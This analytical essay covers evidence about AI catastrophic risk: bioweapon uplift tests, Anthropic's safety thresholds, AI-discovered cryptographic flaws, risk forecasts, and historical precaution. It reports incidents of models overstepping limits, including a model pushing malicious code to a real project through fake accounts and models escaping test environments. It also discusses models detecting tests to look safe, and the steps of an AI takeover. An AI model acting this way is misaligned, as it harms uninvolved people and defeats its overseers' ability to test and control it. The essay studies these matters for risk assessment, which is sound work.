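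Tests of later models have focused more on experts. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's November 2026 results for Claude Mythos 5.2, its most capable model. Teams had 16 hours to work with it on difficult scientific problems. In one exercise, on viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have completed the task in that time without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without it would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with Claude Opus 5.5, released in September. But no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often overestimated how original its ideas were.

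These estimates of time saved are opinions, which are weaker evidence than a comparison with teams that had no AI. The 2025 trial gives a reason for caution about such opinions, because over its eight weeks AI users came to think AI was helping them less, while people without AI became more convinced that it would have helped.

### When a company cannot rule out danger

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections than any of its earlier models, although it had not established that the model needed them. The company's rules required them if a model reached a set level of dangerous ability, or if the company had "not yet determined" that the model was far enough below that level. This is often called the "cannot rule out" standard. Without this standard, the company could release a model under the weaker protections until somebody proved it was dangerous.

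The protections included filters that block a narrow class of information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and more than 100 security controls, mainly to prevent theft of the model. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company had started work on them before it had a model that needed them. The company also said that it might remove them if further tests showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold. Acting on doubt was reasonable here because the company could easily reverse the precaution.

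Safeguards adopted under uncertainty can also block harmless work. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that when Anthropic released the model in June 2026, it redirected almost all biology questions to a weaker one. Users complained that harmless requests triggered the filters and sometimes interrupted their work. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), safeguards of any kind triggered in under 5% of sessions, but the share was presumably far higher for people studying biology. Two months after the release, Anthropic rewrote its rules and cut redirected biology requests by about 85%.

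By then Anthropic had evidence as well as doubt. Constantin reports that the company's own tests found Fable 5 could give a would-be bioweapon maker "significant uplift". This finding does not contradict the laboratory trial, because most of the models in that trial were about a year older.

Anthropic now uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, defined in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. A model reaches the lower threshold, CB-1, if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches the higher one, CB-2, if it could replace the rare experts a group would need to develop a new weapon. In September 2026, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2, though "with some uncertainty". Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported the same judgment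 for that model, partly because it still had several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. In November, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2 either.

In 2025, Anthropic applied stricter protections because of doubt about the lower threshold, but in 2026 it acknowledged uncertainty about the higher threshold and still treated the models as below it. The two decisions are consistent if the models were far enough below CB-2, but outsiders can't easily tell how far is enough. Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, agrees with the November decision but complains that Anthropic does not say what result would have crossed the threshold. He calls its judgements in borderline cases "vibes".

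Mowshowitz also doubts that these tests would reveal a sudden jump in danger before it happened. Each model does slightly better than the last, and each time Anthropic concludes that the remaining weaknesses keep the new model below the threshold. Somebody may later find a way around those weaknesses, for instance by having experts check the model's judgement at the right moments. A model that passed its tests could then become much more dangerous without being changed. Testers can partly guard against this by letting skilled teams try to work around a model's weaknesses, but they cannot try every method that people will later invent.

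### Weaknesses in the cryptography that protects the internet

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026), they said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and reported no attack that had used them. They nevertheless moved the replacement of their own cryptography from several years away to the first half of 2027.

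An earlier sign came in July, when Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, and a better attack on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. These results were a useful early indicator even though neither attack affected any system in use. Within about four months, the companies reported weaknesses in cryptography that people rely on.

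Fewer steps separate ability from harm in cryptography than in biology. An attacker with a practical method for breaking a code does not need to grow anything or learn a manual skill, and can copy the method easily. But the attacker first has to discover or steal the method, and then needs enough computing power to use it and a reachable target that still uses the code.

Waiting for observed harm would also be a poor policy because victims might not know they had been harmed. Spies who can read encrypted messages have a strong reason to keep that secret. If any of the weaknesses affect encryption, an attacker could record messages now and decrypt them later, and replacing the cryptography would not protect the messages already recorded.

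The precaution was also unusually cheap compared with the possible loss, because governments and companies were already moving to post-quantum cryptography, which uses different mathematics to resist attacks by future quantum computers. Suppose a bank would spend $100 million on this change anyway, and hurrying adds $10 million. The precaution costs only the extra $10 million, so the probability of harm needed to justify it is about a tenth of what it would be if the bank had no other reason to change.

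After the July findings, the cryptographer Matthew Green similarly argued that there "could not be a better time" for AI to become good at breaking codes, unless it breaks the new ones too (quoted in Willison, 2026). That exception matters because HAWK was itself designed to withstand quantum computers. Anthropic and OpenAI say their December findings do not affect the official US post-quantum standards, but further research could find flaws in those as well. Organisations that can easily replace one algorithm with another will be safer than those that assume this change will be the last.

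The public has to take much of this on trust, because the companies are withholding their methods and did not name the algorithms. They told the US government first, and it called for a faster transition on 2 December. Eight large technology companies supported that call the same day in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026). Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'*, took the companies' statement as a strong sign that no sudden collapse of cryptography was coming. Secrecy makes sense for an unfixed flaw, but secret evidence would be a weak basis for a measure that cost much more or had no other justification.

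### A model that attacked a real software project

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, discovered that its cybersecurity tests had affected real people. Its testers had asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a simulated network. In the most serious case, according to AISI (2026), the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. AISI found that no harm had resulted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the scope of the test in nine of 43 runs.

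The test conditions made such behaviour more likely. Testers had left internet access on and switched off the safeguards that Anthropic uses in its general release models. They had also set up some tasks incorrectly, with no apparent solution, and AISI told the news site Cyber Daily that this had "pushed" the models towards more extreme methods. The nine runs in 43 are therefore weak evidence of how often the model would do this in ordinary use, but they show that it could happen without anyone asking for it. AISI admitted that it had not expected behaviour this severe.

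A model that wrongly concludes that real people are simulated is dangerous even if it would never knowingly hurt anyone. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the incident in a simulation to examine whether the model had thought the original was simulated. They found that its written reasoning often concluded, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. The model also frequently attacked in situations where, when they asked it directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other companies.

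On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from a test environment and reached the working systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* describes the three cases Anthropic found, in which a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. Anthropic already had the records but had not noticed the incidents before this search.

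By September Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophe from models acting against their developers' intentions as "low", up from "very low", citing increased uncertainty after the recent incidents. AISI no longer turns on internet access by default in its cyber tests, a precaution worth taking because a test for dangerous behaviour can itself put people at risk.

### Models that recognise tests

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it otherwise would. Newer Claude models behaved better than Mythos 5 when testers repeated the AISI scenario, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagreed about why. The improvement may have come from better training, or the newer models may have recognised the test.

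Passing a safety test is weaker evidence of safety if a dangerous model can detect the test and behave well during it. Suppose, for illustration, that a safe model passes 95% of the time and a dangerous one passes 20% of the time. A pass is then almost five times as likely from the safe model. If the dangerous model detects the test half the time, and then behaves as well as the safe one, it passes 57.5% of the time, and a pass is only about 1.7 times as likely from the safe model. If it always detects the test, it passes as often as the safe model, so a pass is no evidence of safety.

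A failure is much harder to explain away than a pass. In the same example, a failure is 16 times as likely from a dangerous model as from a safe one if the dangerous model never recognises the test, and still 8.5 times as likely if it does so half the time. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. More realistic tests would make passes more informative, but AISI warns that a sophisticated model might still attempt sabotage only when it was confident of success.

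### Companies that grade themselves

Anthropic writes its own thresholds, runs many of the tests, decides whether a model has crossed a threshold and then sells the model. Three new versions of its safety policy took effect between late April and early July 2026, according to its published history. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also lists a change to its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. A company may learn something that justifies such a change, but if it revises a threshold as its models get close to it, outsiders need to see whether the same test results would have crossed the old threshold.

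Announcing that a model is dangerous and limiting access to it delays some sales but also advertises a powerful product, so commercial pressure can work for or against doing so. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) describes two companies that both wanted to sell shares to the public while convincing governments that their products were safe. OpenAI had just said that its Astra model reached the company's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity and that it would at first limit the model's strongest abilities in that area to trusted testers.

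Outside testing helps, though some outside testers are more independent than others. One funder of the laboratory trial was the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The Forum had a representative on the advisory board but no authority over the design. The researchers also registered their main measure in advance and assessed samples without knowing which group they came from. These safeguards make it harder for a funder's interests to affect the result. A company that published its pass marks before testing a model would gain some of the same credibility.

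### Results that go out of date

The laboratory trial ended in August 2025, and its results appeared in February 2026. By November 2026, Anthropic had released Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2. When new models keep appearing, a finding that models cannot do something quickly goes out of date, though a finding that they can do it usually remains true. A regulator who relies on a reassuring result should therefore have at least a shorter version of the test repeated on new models.

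Repeating an eight-week trial for every release would be impractical. It would be more practical to run a large trial occasionally and use quick tests in between, after checking that the quick tests predict who succeeds in the laboratory. The 2025 trial suggests that knowledge tests alone do not predict success well enough, at least for beginners.

### Warning signs that harm never follows

Some indicators may be false alarms. AI models have outperformed experts on biology tests, but there is no known attack in which AI gave a beginner decisive help. The absence of such attacks is weak evidence that high scores are a false alarm, because the attacks would be rare even if high scores did indicate danger. If a dangerous ability raised the chance of an attack from 0.1% to 1% a year, five years without an attack would still be 95% likely, compared with 99.5% without the ability.

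Researchers can learn more by checking for the steps that would come before harm. If people with bad intentions were using AI for weapons work, companies should see some of them trying. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used its models "in ways that could support biological weapons development" (CBS News, *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*). This is evidence of worrying use, although it comes from the company and the same work can have peaceful purposes. The case for restrictions aimed at beginners would become much weaker if repeated laboratory trials with much better models still found no benefit to beginners and thorough investigations found few serious attempts.

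## Estimates of catastrophic risk and what the deepfake record says about them

No one can measure the chance of an AI catastrophe directly, so researchers ask people to estimate it. The estimates range from practically zero to about 50%, depending on who is answering, how many years the question covers, and whether it is about human extinction or something broader, such as AI systems taking control away from people.

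### How researchers collect the estimates

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-term predictions, for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. From June to October they made forecasts, explained their reasons and tried to persuade each other. Forecasts about extinction by 2100 could not yet be checked, so the organisers rewarded participants for predicting each other's answers.

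Narayanan and Kapoor, the Princeton computer scientists who reviewed WIRED's list of deepfakes, give the tournament's estimates of the probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). The middle half of each group's estimates fell between the lower and upper quartiles.

| Group | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
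|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | close to 0% | 0.38% | 1% |

Few participants changed their minds, even though the organisers paid for persuasive arguments. In a later project, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. The two groups then looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their estimates the most.

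Surveys reach many more people but require much less work from each. AI Impacts surveyed AI scientists in 2016 and every year from 2022 to 2024, according to its *FAQ*. DailyAI reports that the median respondent in the 2023 survey gave at least a 5% chance that advanced AI would lead to human extinction or something similarly bad. Between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, depending on the wording of the question. Scientists who worry about AI may have been more willing to answer, which would make these figures too high. Knowing how AI systems work also doesn't mean that the respondents know how governments, companies and criminals will behave once they have better ones.

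Biological risk is a somewhat easier subject, because researchers can test some of the steps that lead to harm. The Forecasting Research Institute has convened panels of experts and skilled forecasters on biological risk from language models, according to its *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Such forecasts can still be wrong. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, experts and forecasters overestimated how many beginners would succeed, with or without AI, apparently because they underestimated how hard laboratory work is.

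### Forecasters mostly underestimated capability

By mid-2025, the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. Four of these questions were about AI: three on scores on sets of test problems, and one on when an AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The Forecasting Research Institute found that, across these four questions, the experts had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, and the superforecasters 9.7%. Both groups gave the lowest probability to the Olympiad result, 8.6% from the experts and 2.3% from the superforecasters.

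If the four outcomes were independent, they would be about 65 times as likely under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters'. But all four reflect the same rapid improvement in language models, so they are closer to a single piece of evidence, which would favour the experts by a factor of two to four. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. People who did well on these questions shared no consistent view of long-term risk, so the results do not show whose extinction estimate to trust.

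The superforecasters' low extinction estimates also don't seem to depend much on slow progress. According to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, the median superforecaster gave a 1% chance that artificial general intelligence, AI roughly as capable as people in most tasks, would exist by 2030, but about a 75% chance that it would by 2100. Dividing their 0.38% risk of extinction by 75% gives a risk of about 0.5% if such AI arrives. This rough calculation suggests they expected humanity to survive even then. If such AI arrives decades earlier than they expected, people will have less time to prepare, which is a reason to raise the 0.5%, though not necessarily to 3%.

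More recent forecasts of capability were also too low. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions, including his own. In August 2025 he expected AI to solve 32% of FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and by September it was solving 94%. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent expected AI to solve a famous open mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

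Ajeya Cotra of METR, a research group that measures AI capabilities, had a similar experience. In January 2026 Cotra predicted that by the end of the year the best models would complete half of software tasks that take a human expert 24 hours. Less than two months later, a new model had already reached about 12 hours, though the measurement was very uncertain. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called the forecast much too conservative.

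Some forecasts predicted faster progress than occurred. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published a scenario called AI 2027 in which AI takes over AI research in 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that progress on measurable quantities had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later raised their estimate to 75%. Todd found that AI companies' leaders had been slightly too optimistic.

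People can underestimate how well AI will do in tests and still correctly predict, or even exaggerate, its effects. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected little change in GDP or employment by now. Many of the warnings about election deepfakes exaggerated the effects.

### The revisions of November 2026

The AI Futures Project has moved its forecast dates both later and earlier. In January 2026, the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported a move to later dates. A few months later, the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's estimate of when coding will be automated from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) made almost no changes.

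The shift in November was much larger. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. They mean an AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work would exist before 2028.

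Their main evidence was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and that AI caused perhaps 80% of the speed-up. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI's contribution alone made progress 1.7 times as fast. In August, even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of such a large effect by November. Either the model was badly wrong or METR's estimate is too high, and METR said the true speed-up could easily be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Most of the group's simpler methods, which extend recent trends, also give dates in 2027, but several of them use the same company's data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

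Many other people were revising their forecasts too. Croxton reported in *‘I was seriously wrong’* (2026) that some experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as 2027. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and worried that some people were overreacting. He recommended plans that work whether or not superintelligence arrives in 2027.

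These are all forecasts of capability, but Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback who recently joined the OpenAI Foundation's board, has made a forecast of harm. *‘Sock puppets’* (Field, 2026) reports that he told an audience in Toronto he saw a "high risk" of AI taking over within three years. He uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursuing their own goals are in charge and people can no longer stop them, according to *Driverless* (Wells, 2026). Christiano thinks many people would probably die, but not necessarily everyone, so his figures can't be compared directly with the tournament's estimates of extinction.

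A week later Christiano, speaking as a private citizen, said the risk of AI takeover over the next year was closer to 10% than to 1%. He also gave "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence in that time unless the industry slowed down (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports his three-year estimate as near 50% if AI companies take no proactive steps.

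If a takeover requires superintelligence, Christiano's one-year figures imply that people would lose control in roughly three out of ten cases where it arrived. The mathematics results and METR measurements he cites are good evidence about when superintelligence might arrive, but provide little evidence about whether people could control it. On the question of control, he relies on other evidence, such as the UK test in which Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project. According to Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, he also judges that no single current method has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control.

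Many researchers are worried without endorsing such figures. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced AI. But *Inside the labs, the doom consensus cracks* (Linford, 2026) reported in September that some employees of OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind called warnings of extinction vague.

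### The argument against using these probabilities

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should not base policy on any of these estimates of extinction risk. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of a reference class of similar drivers, but there is no reference class for extinction by AI. Forecasters have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people instead, but none of these shows how likely people are to build superintelligent AI or to lose control of it.

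A good theory can sometimes make up for missing cases. No asteroid has wiped out humanity, but scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can work out how often large ones should occur. They can also use physics and data from nuclear tests to estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI has no comparable theory, because the outcome depends on future inventions and on how people govern them. They read the tournament participants' explanations and found speculation of the kind anyone might offer.

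A good track record does little to make up for lacking both. Success in predicting elections is weak evidence of skill at predicting extinction, and ordinary scoring hardly detects exaggeration of very small risks. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who always know the true probability, one of whom never gives a figure below 1%. That forecaster might call a one-in-a-million danger 10,000 times as likely as it is, but someone using the Brier score would need around a trillion forecasts to be 95% sure of seeing the accurate one score better.

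Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who fear extinction are more likely to take up forecasting it. There are also reasons the estimates might be too low, but Narayanan and Kapoor set these aside because they think anyone who wants to restrict other people's freedom has to justify it. They want governments to reject limits on AI development and choose policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible.

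### Replies

A government that refuses to estimate the risk still has to decide what to do. The hypothetical safety-testing rule in the discussion of decision theory was worth adopting if the harm was more than 0.4% likely. A government that rejects the rule but accepts its other figures is acting as if the probability were lower than that. Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that the state needs reasons its citizens could accept before it restricts their freedom. That is a serious argument about the burden of proof, but citizens who fear a catastrophe can also ask the state to justify doing nothing.

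They come close to giving a number themselves. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because she put the chance of doom at only 15%. They objected that this was about a thousand times too high to count as optimism, which would put the limit for an optimist at around 0.015%.

One reader commented under the essay to ask how Narayanan and Kapoor can know that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk if nobody can estimate it. They might have an answer, since people can know whether a measure raises or lowers a risk without knowing how large the risk is. Smoke alarms, for example, reduce deaths from fire even in houses whose chance of burning nobody has calculated. But Narayanan and Kapoor would need to explain how restrictions increase the risk, and that explanation would need evidence too.

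A disaster can also be foreseeable before there are any statistics on it. The Center for AI Policy's *Finding the Evidence for Evidence-Based AI Regulations* (2024) gives the example of Mount St. Helens, which geologists expected to erupt for the first time in more than a century. The example supports acting on good signs of an unprecedented event, but it applies less well to AI, because geologists had studied many other volcanoes and understood roughly how an eruption builds up.

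*A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (Hickman 2024), a direct reply from an employee of the forecasting site Metaculus, defends giving probabilities even for rare or unique events. Numbers at least show whether people disagree. One official may call the risk "real" and another "remote" when both mean 1%. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn 2026) accepts that expert guesses may be the best evidence available, but also recommends other ways of handling uncertainty. For instance, a government could check whether a measure is worth taking at both the sceptics' 0.12% and the worried group's 20%, and focus on the cases where the answer changes.

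A single probability of doom is also ambiguous because it depends on how people respond to the danger. Another reader of the essay pointed out that if astronomers found a large asteroid heading for Earth, people would try to deflect it. A forecaster sure that they would succeed could put the risk near zero, but people would still need to try. Governments therefore need pairs of conditional forecasts, one with a given measure in place and one without it. Christiano's 50% is one forecast from such a pair. AI systems now match the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, but *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists conditional forecasts among the kinds on which researchers still have to find out how well AI systems perform.

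Narayanan and Kapoor are right that nobody has good enough grounds to tell a government that the risk of extinction is 3% rather than 0.3%. That uncertainty is a reason to consider a wide range of probabilities rather than settle on a low one.

### From a quiet election to a lower estimate

Some people would discount warnings of catastrophe because the warnings about deepfakes did not come true. Casado made this kind of argument when he cited the 2024 election to oppose new AI laws. A hypothetical example shows how large the discount should be.

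Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that prominent warnings about AI are reliable. A quiet election in 2024 had a 40% chance of happening if they are, and a 90% chance if they aren't. After the quiet election, the probability that the warnings are reliable is

0.5 × 0.4 / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.9) ≈ 31%

Suppose a catastrophe is 5% likely if the warnings are reliable and 0.5% likely otherwise. Before the election, this person's estimate was the average of the two, 2.75%. Afterwards, it was 0.31 × 5% + 0.69 × 0.5%, or about 1.9%.

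The fall of almost a third would rarely change a decision. The testing rule, with its threshold of 0.4%, is still worth adopting, and a ban that needs a probability of 50% is still not. The quiet election matters only for measures with thresholds between 1.9% and 2.75%. Other assumptions give larger or smaller discounts:

| Change to the example | Estimate before | Estimate after |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.75% | 1.9% |
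| A quiet election was only 10% likely if warnings are reliable | 2.75% | 0.95% |
| A quiet election was 90% likely either way | 2.75% | 2.75% |
| Warnings start with a 10% chance of being reliable | 0.95% | 0.71% |
| Catastrophe is 0.01% likely if warnings are unreliable | 2.5% | 1.5% |
| There is only a 20% chance that elections are relevant to catastrophe | 2.75% | 2.6% |

The discount matters most to someone who already doubted the warnings, thought they clearly predicted a disrupted election, and has no other reason to expect a catastrophe. If the second, fourth and fifth rows all apply, the estimate falls from 0.51% to 0.07%, and this person should now reject the testing rule. Few of the warnings about 2024 were definite enough to justify the 10% in the second row, since most were only that disruption was possible.

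The calculation also treats reliability as a single quality that all warnings about AI share. If it is, the other warnings count too, and using only the election warnings biases the estimate downward. People who warned that AI would quickly become very capable have a good record. Suppose the progress of 2025 and 2026 was twice as likely if the warnings are reliable as it was if they are not. Adding that evidence raises the estimate from 1.9% to 2.6%, almost back to where it started. The accurate warnings about sexual deepfakes and fraud would raise it further.

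### Where the comparison is weak

Law professors, officials and journalists made many of the best-known predictions about deepfakes, while much of the concern about takeover comes from people who build or study advanced AI. But most of the AI researchers in the 2023 survey were also concerned about deepfakes.

The harms would also come about differently. An election deepfake has to reach many voters and change their minds while the other side is talking to them too. Neither an engineered virus nor an AI system that broke into a network would need to win over the public. The lessons of the elections are more relevant to catastrophes that do depend on persuasion, such as the scenario some tournament participants imagined in which AI takes over critical systems by persuading the people who operate them. Even then, persuading one operator differs from persuading an electorate.

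Elections recur, so people can learn from one and prepare for the next. There may be no second chance after an AI takeover, and the years before it could look as safe as the years before a false alarm. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal explains that counting deaths from AI so far would probably suggest a very low chance of extinction. But that count would describe present systems, and people are worried about future ones. Past extinction warnings are also a biased sample, because nobody would be around to record one that came true.

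A country can also recover from a bad election more easily than from a disaster that kills most of its people. Because the loss would be greater, a precaution against the disaster is worth taking at a lower probability. The size of the loss doesn't make the disaster more probable, though people sometimes argue as if it did. Someone could lower their estimate of catastrophic risk to account fully for the failed deepfake warnings and still support the same precautions.

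### What carries over

The deepfake forecasters' most common mistake was to assume that once people could do something harmful, they would do it often and succeed. Forecasts of catastrophe can go wrong in the same way. An AI that tries to take control may have to hide its aims, escape monitoring, obtain money or computers, and overcome people who try to stop it. If each step has an independent 50% chance of success, the AI gets through all four about 6% of the time. A forecaster who overlooks two of the steps will estimate 25%. The error is smaller if the steps are linked, since a system capable enough to hide its aims might also find the other steps easy.

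Forecasters who think mainly about intelligence may overlook ordinary obstacles. Andrea Castagna, an AI policy researcher in Brussels, told the Irish Examiner that a military could not simply fit a superintelligent computer into strategic plans it had spent 20 years writing. In tests, beginners with excellent advice still struggled to assemble DNA. Such obstacles can delay a danger without removing it, and a more capable system may find a way around them.

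Forecasters can also overlook what defenders will do. Before the 2024 elections, AI companies refused hundreds of thousands of requests for images of candidates, and fact-checkers answered some fakes within hours. A forecast of catastrophe that assumes nobody reacts to early trouble will overestimate the risk, though it may be what a government needs when deciding whether to react. Readers can tell whether a forecast makes this assumption only if the forecaster tells them, as Christiano did. Defences may also be too slow to prevent a catastrophe, since fact-checkers had hours or days to respond and an AI system might act in minutes.

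Overstating risks also does political damage. In *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, Leicht (2024) thought the dangers were real but argued that campaigners for AI safety had lost credibility by warning about threats that did not yet exist. Policy groups usually hedged their claims carefully, but after a hurried meeting or a news story, officials remembered the frightening scenario and forgot the hedge. Leicht's main example is biological weapons, which made AI risk vivid to politicians. Some of them came to think the danger was far more urgent than it was, and they trusted the campaigners less when studies found that the models of the time gave little help with such weapons.

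Less than two years later, Anthropic's tests found that Claude Fable 5 could give a would-be bioweapon maker significant help. So the general warning may have been early rather than wrong, as were many warnings about deepfakes in campaigns. Officials who stopped listening in 2024 because of the exaggeration would have been less ready for the better evidence in 2026. Early warnings do the most damage when they include no date or conditions, because then nobody can tell whether they have failed.

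The forecasts of November 2026 are better in this respect. Suppose one person gives a 50% chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028, and another gives 5%. If companies don't slow down and no such AI appears, that outcome will have been 1.9 times as likely under the second forecast as under the first. This is slightly weaker evidence than the quiet election in the example above (a ratio of 2.25), but it tests forecasts by some of the people who warn of catastrophe, about the technology they warn about. If such AI does appear, that outcome will have been ten times as likely under the first forecast. Neither result would show how likely people are to keep control of such AI.

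## Early warnings in other fields, heeded and ignored

The record of forecasts about AI is short, but researchers now know whether many of the first warnings about older technologies were right.

### Tobacco and fossil fuels

Lung cancer among men over 45 rose sixfold between 1930 and 1945. According to *Medicine and the Public*, a history of British health policy, people at first thought that better diagnosis might explain the rise. In 1947 Sir Ernest Kennaway published a study of post-mortem records that pointed to cigarettes, but such statistical evidence carried little weight at the time. Researchers published solid evidence in 1950, and the tobacco industry began trying to discredit it almost immediately, according to *Social Studies of Science and denialism*.

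In 1954 the heads of the biggest US tobacco companies set up a research committee. *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature* describes how John Hill, the head of a public relations firm, convinced them that they could sow more doubt by funding science than by shunning it. *Employing the Precautionary Principle to Evaluate the Use of E-Cigarettes* recounts that the US Surgeon General called excessive smoking a cause of lung cancer in 1957. A famous official report followed in 1964. Yet in 1965, Casper and colleagues note, a cancer doctor was still urging Congress not to act without "reasonably positive evidence". Cigarette packets in the United States carried no health warning until 1966. The European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?* estimates that more than 40 years passed before governments used what scientists knew about smoking to protect the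 public.

Tobacco shows how long an industry can keep a dispute going after the evidence is good. But it is a poor guide to speculative harms, because smokers were already dying in large numbers.

Climate change is a closer comparison, since scientists predicted most of the harm before anyone could measure it. Advisers warned US President Lyndon Johnson about carbon dioxide in 1965, and an Exxon scientist briefed the company's managers in 1977. *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) compared Exxon's internal projections with the warming that followed and found that most of them were accurate. The company emphasised the uncertainty in public. Governments signed the first climate treaty in 1992 but did not agree on binding targets for rich countries until 1997.

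In 1990 the physicist Fred Singer called the science of global warming "too uncertain to justify drastic action at this time". Casper and colleagues print this line and the 1965 testimony beside a passage from Lofgren's letter against SB 1047, and invite readers to guess which is which. The resemblance proves little, because the same statement about a false alarm would have been right. It is more useful to ask whether the people demanding proof are withholding evidence of their own, and whether they will say what evidence would satisfy them. Exxon withheld its own research, but Lofgren had no internal research to withhold.

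### Action on unsettled science

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer that shields life from ultraviolet light. Thirteen years later governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to halve CFCs by 2000, according to NOAA's *Plan of Action on the Ozone Layer*.

*The Case of the Montreal Protocol* (Benedick 2005), Senate testimony by the chief US negotiator, describes how weak the evidence was when the treaty was signed. Thirty years of measurements had shown no statistically meaningful loss of ozone over the middle latitudes. Computer models gave conflicting predictions each time scientists refined them, and the few ground-level measurements of ultraviolet light showed a decrease. In 1985, British scientists had reported a large seasonal hole in the ozone over Antarctica,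 but it did not fit the models, and most experts thought it might have a natural cause. Scientists did not have hard evidence against CFCs until March 1988, six months after the treaty was signed.

That evidence also showed that the treaty was too weak, because the models behind it had not predicted the collapse of Antarctic ozone. Chlorine over Antarctica had tripled without any visible effect on ozone before it passed an unsuspected threshold. US and Japanese satellites gave no warning because their software discarded readings so far below the expected range. The negotiators had built regular scientific reviews into the treaty, and governments later extended it from 8 chemicals to more than 90 and brought the deadlines forward.

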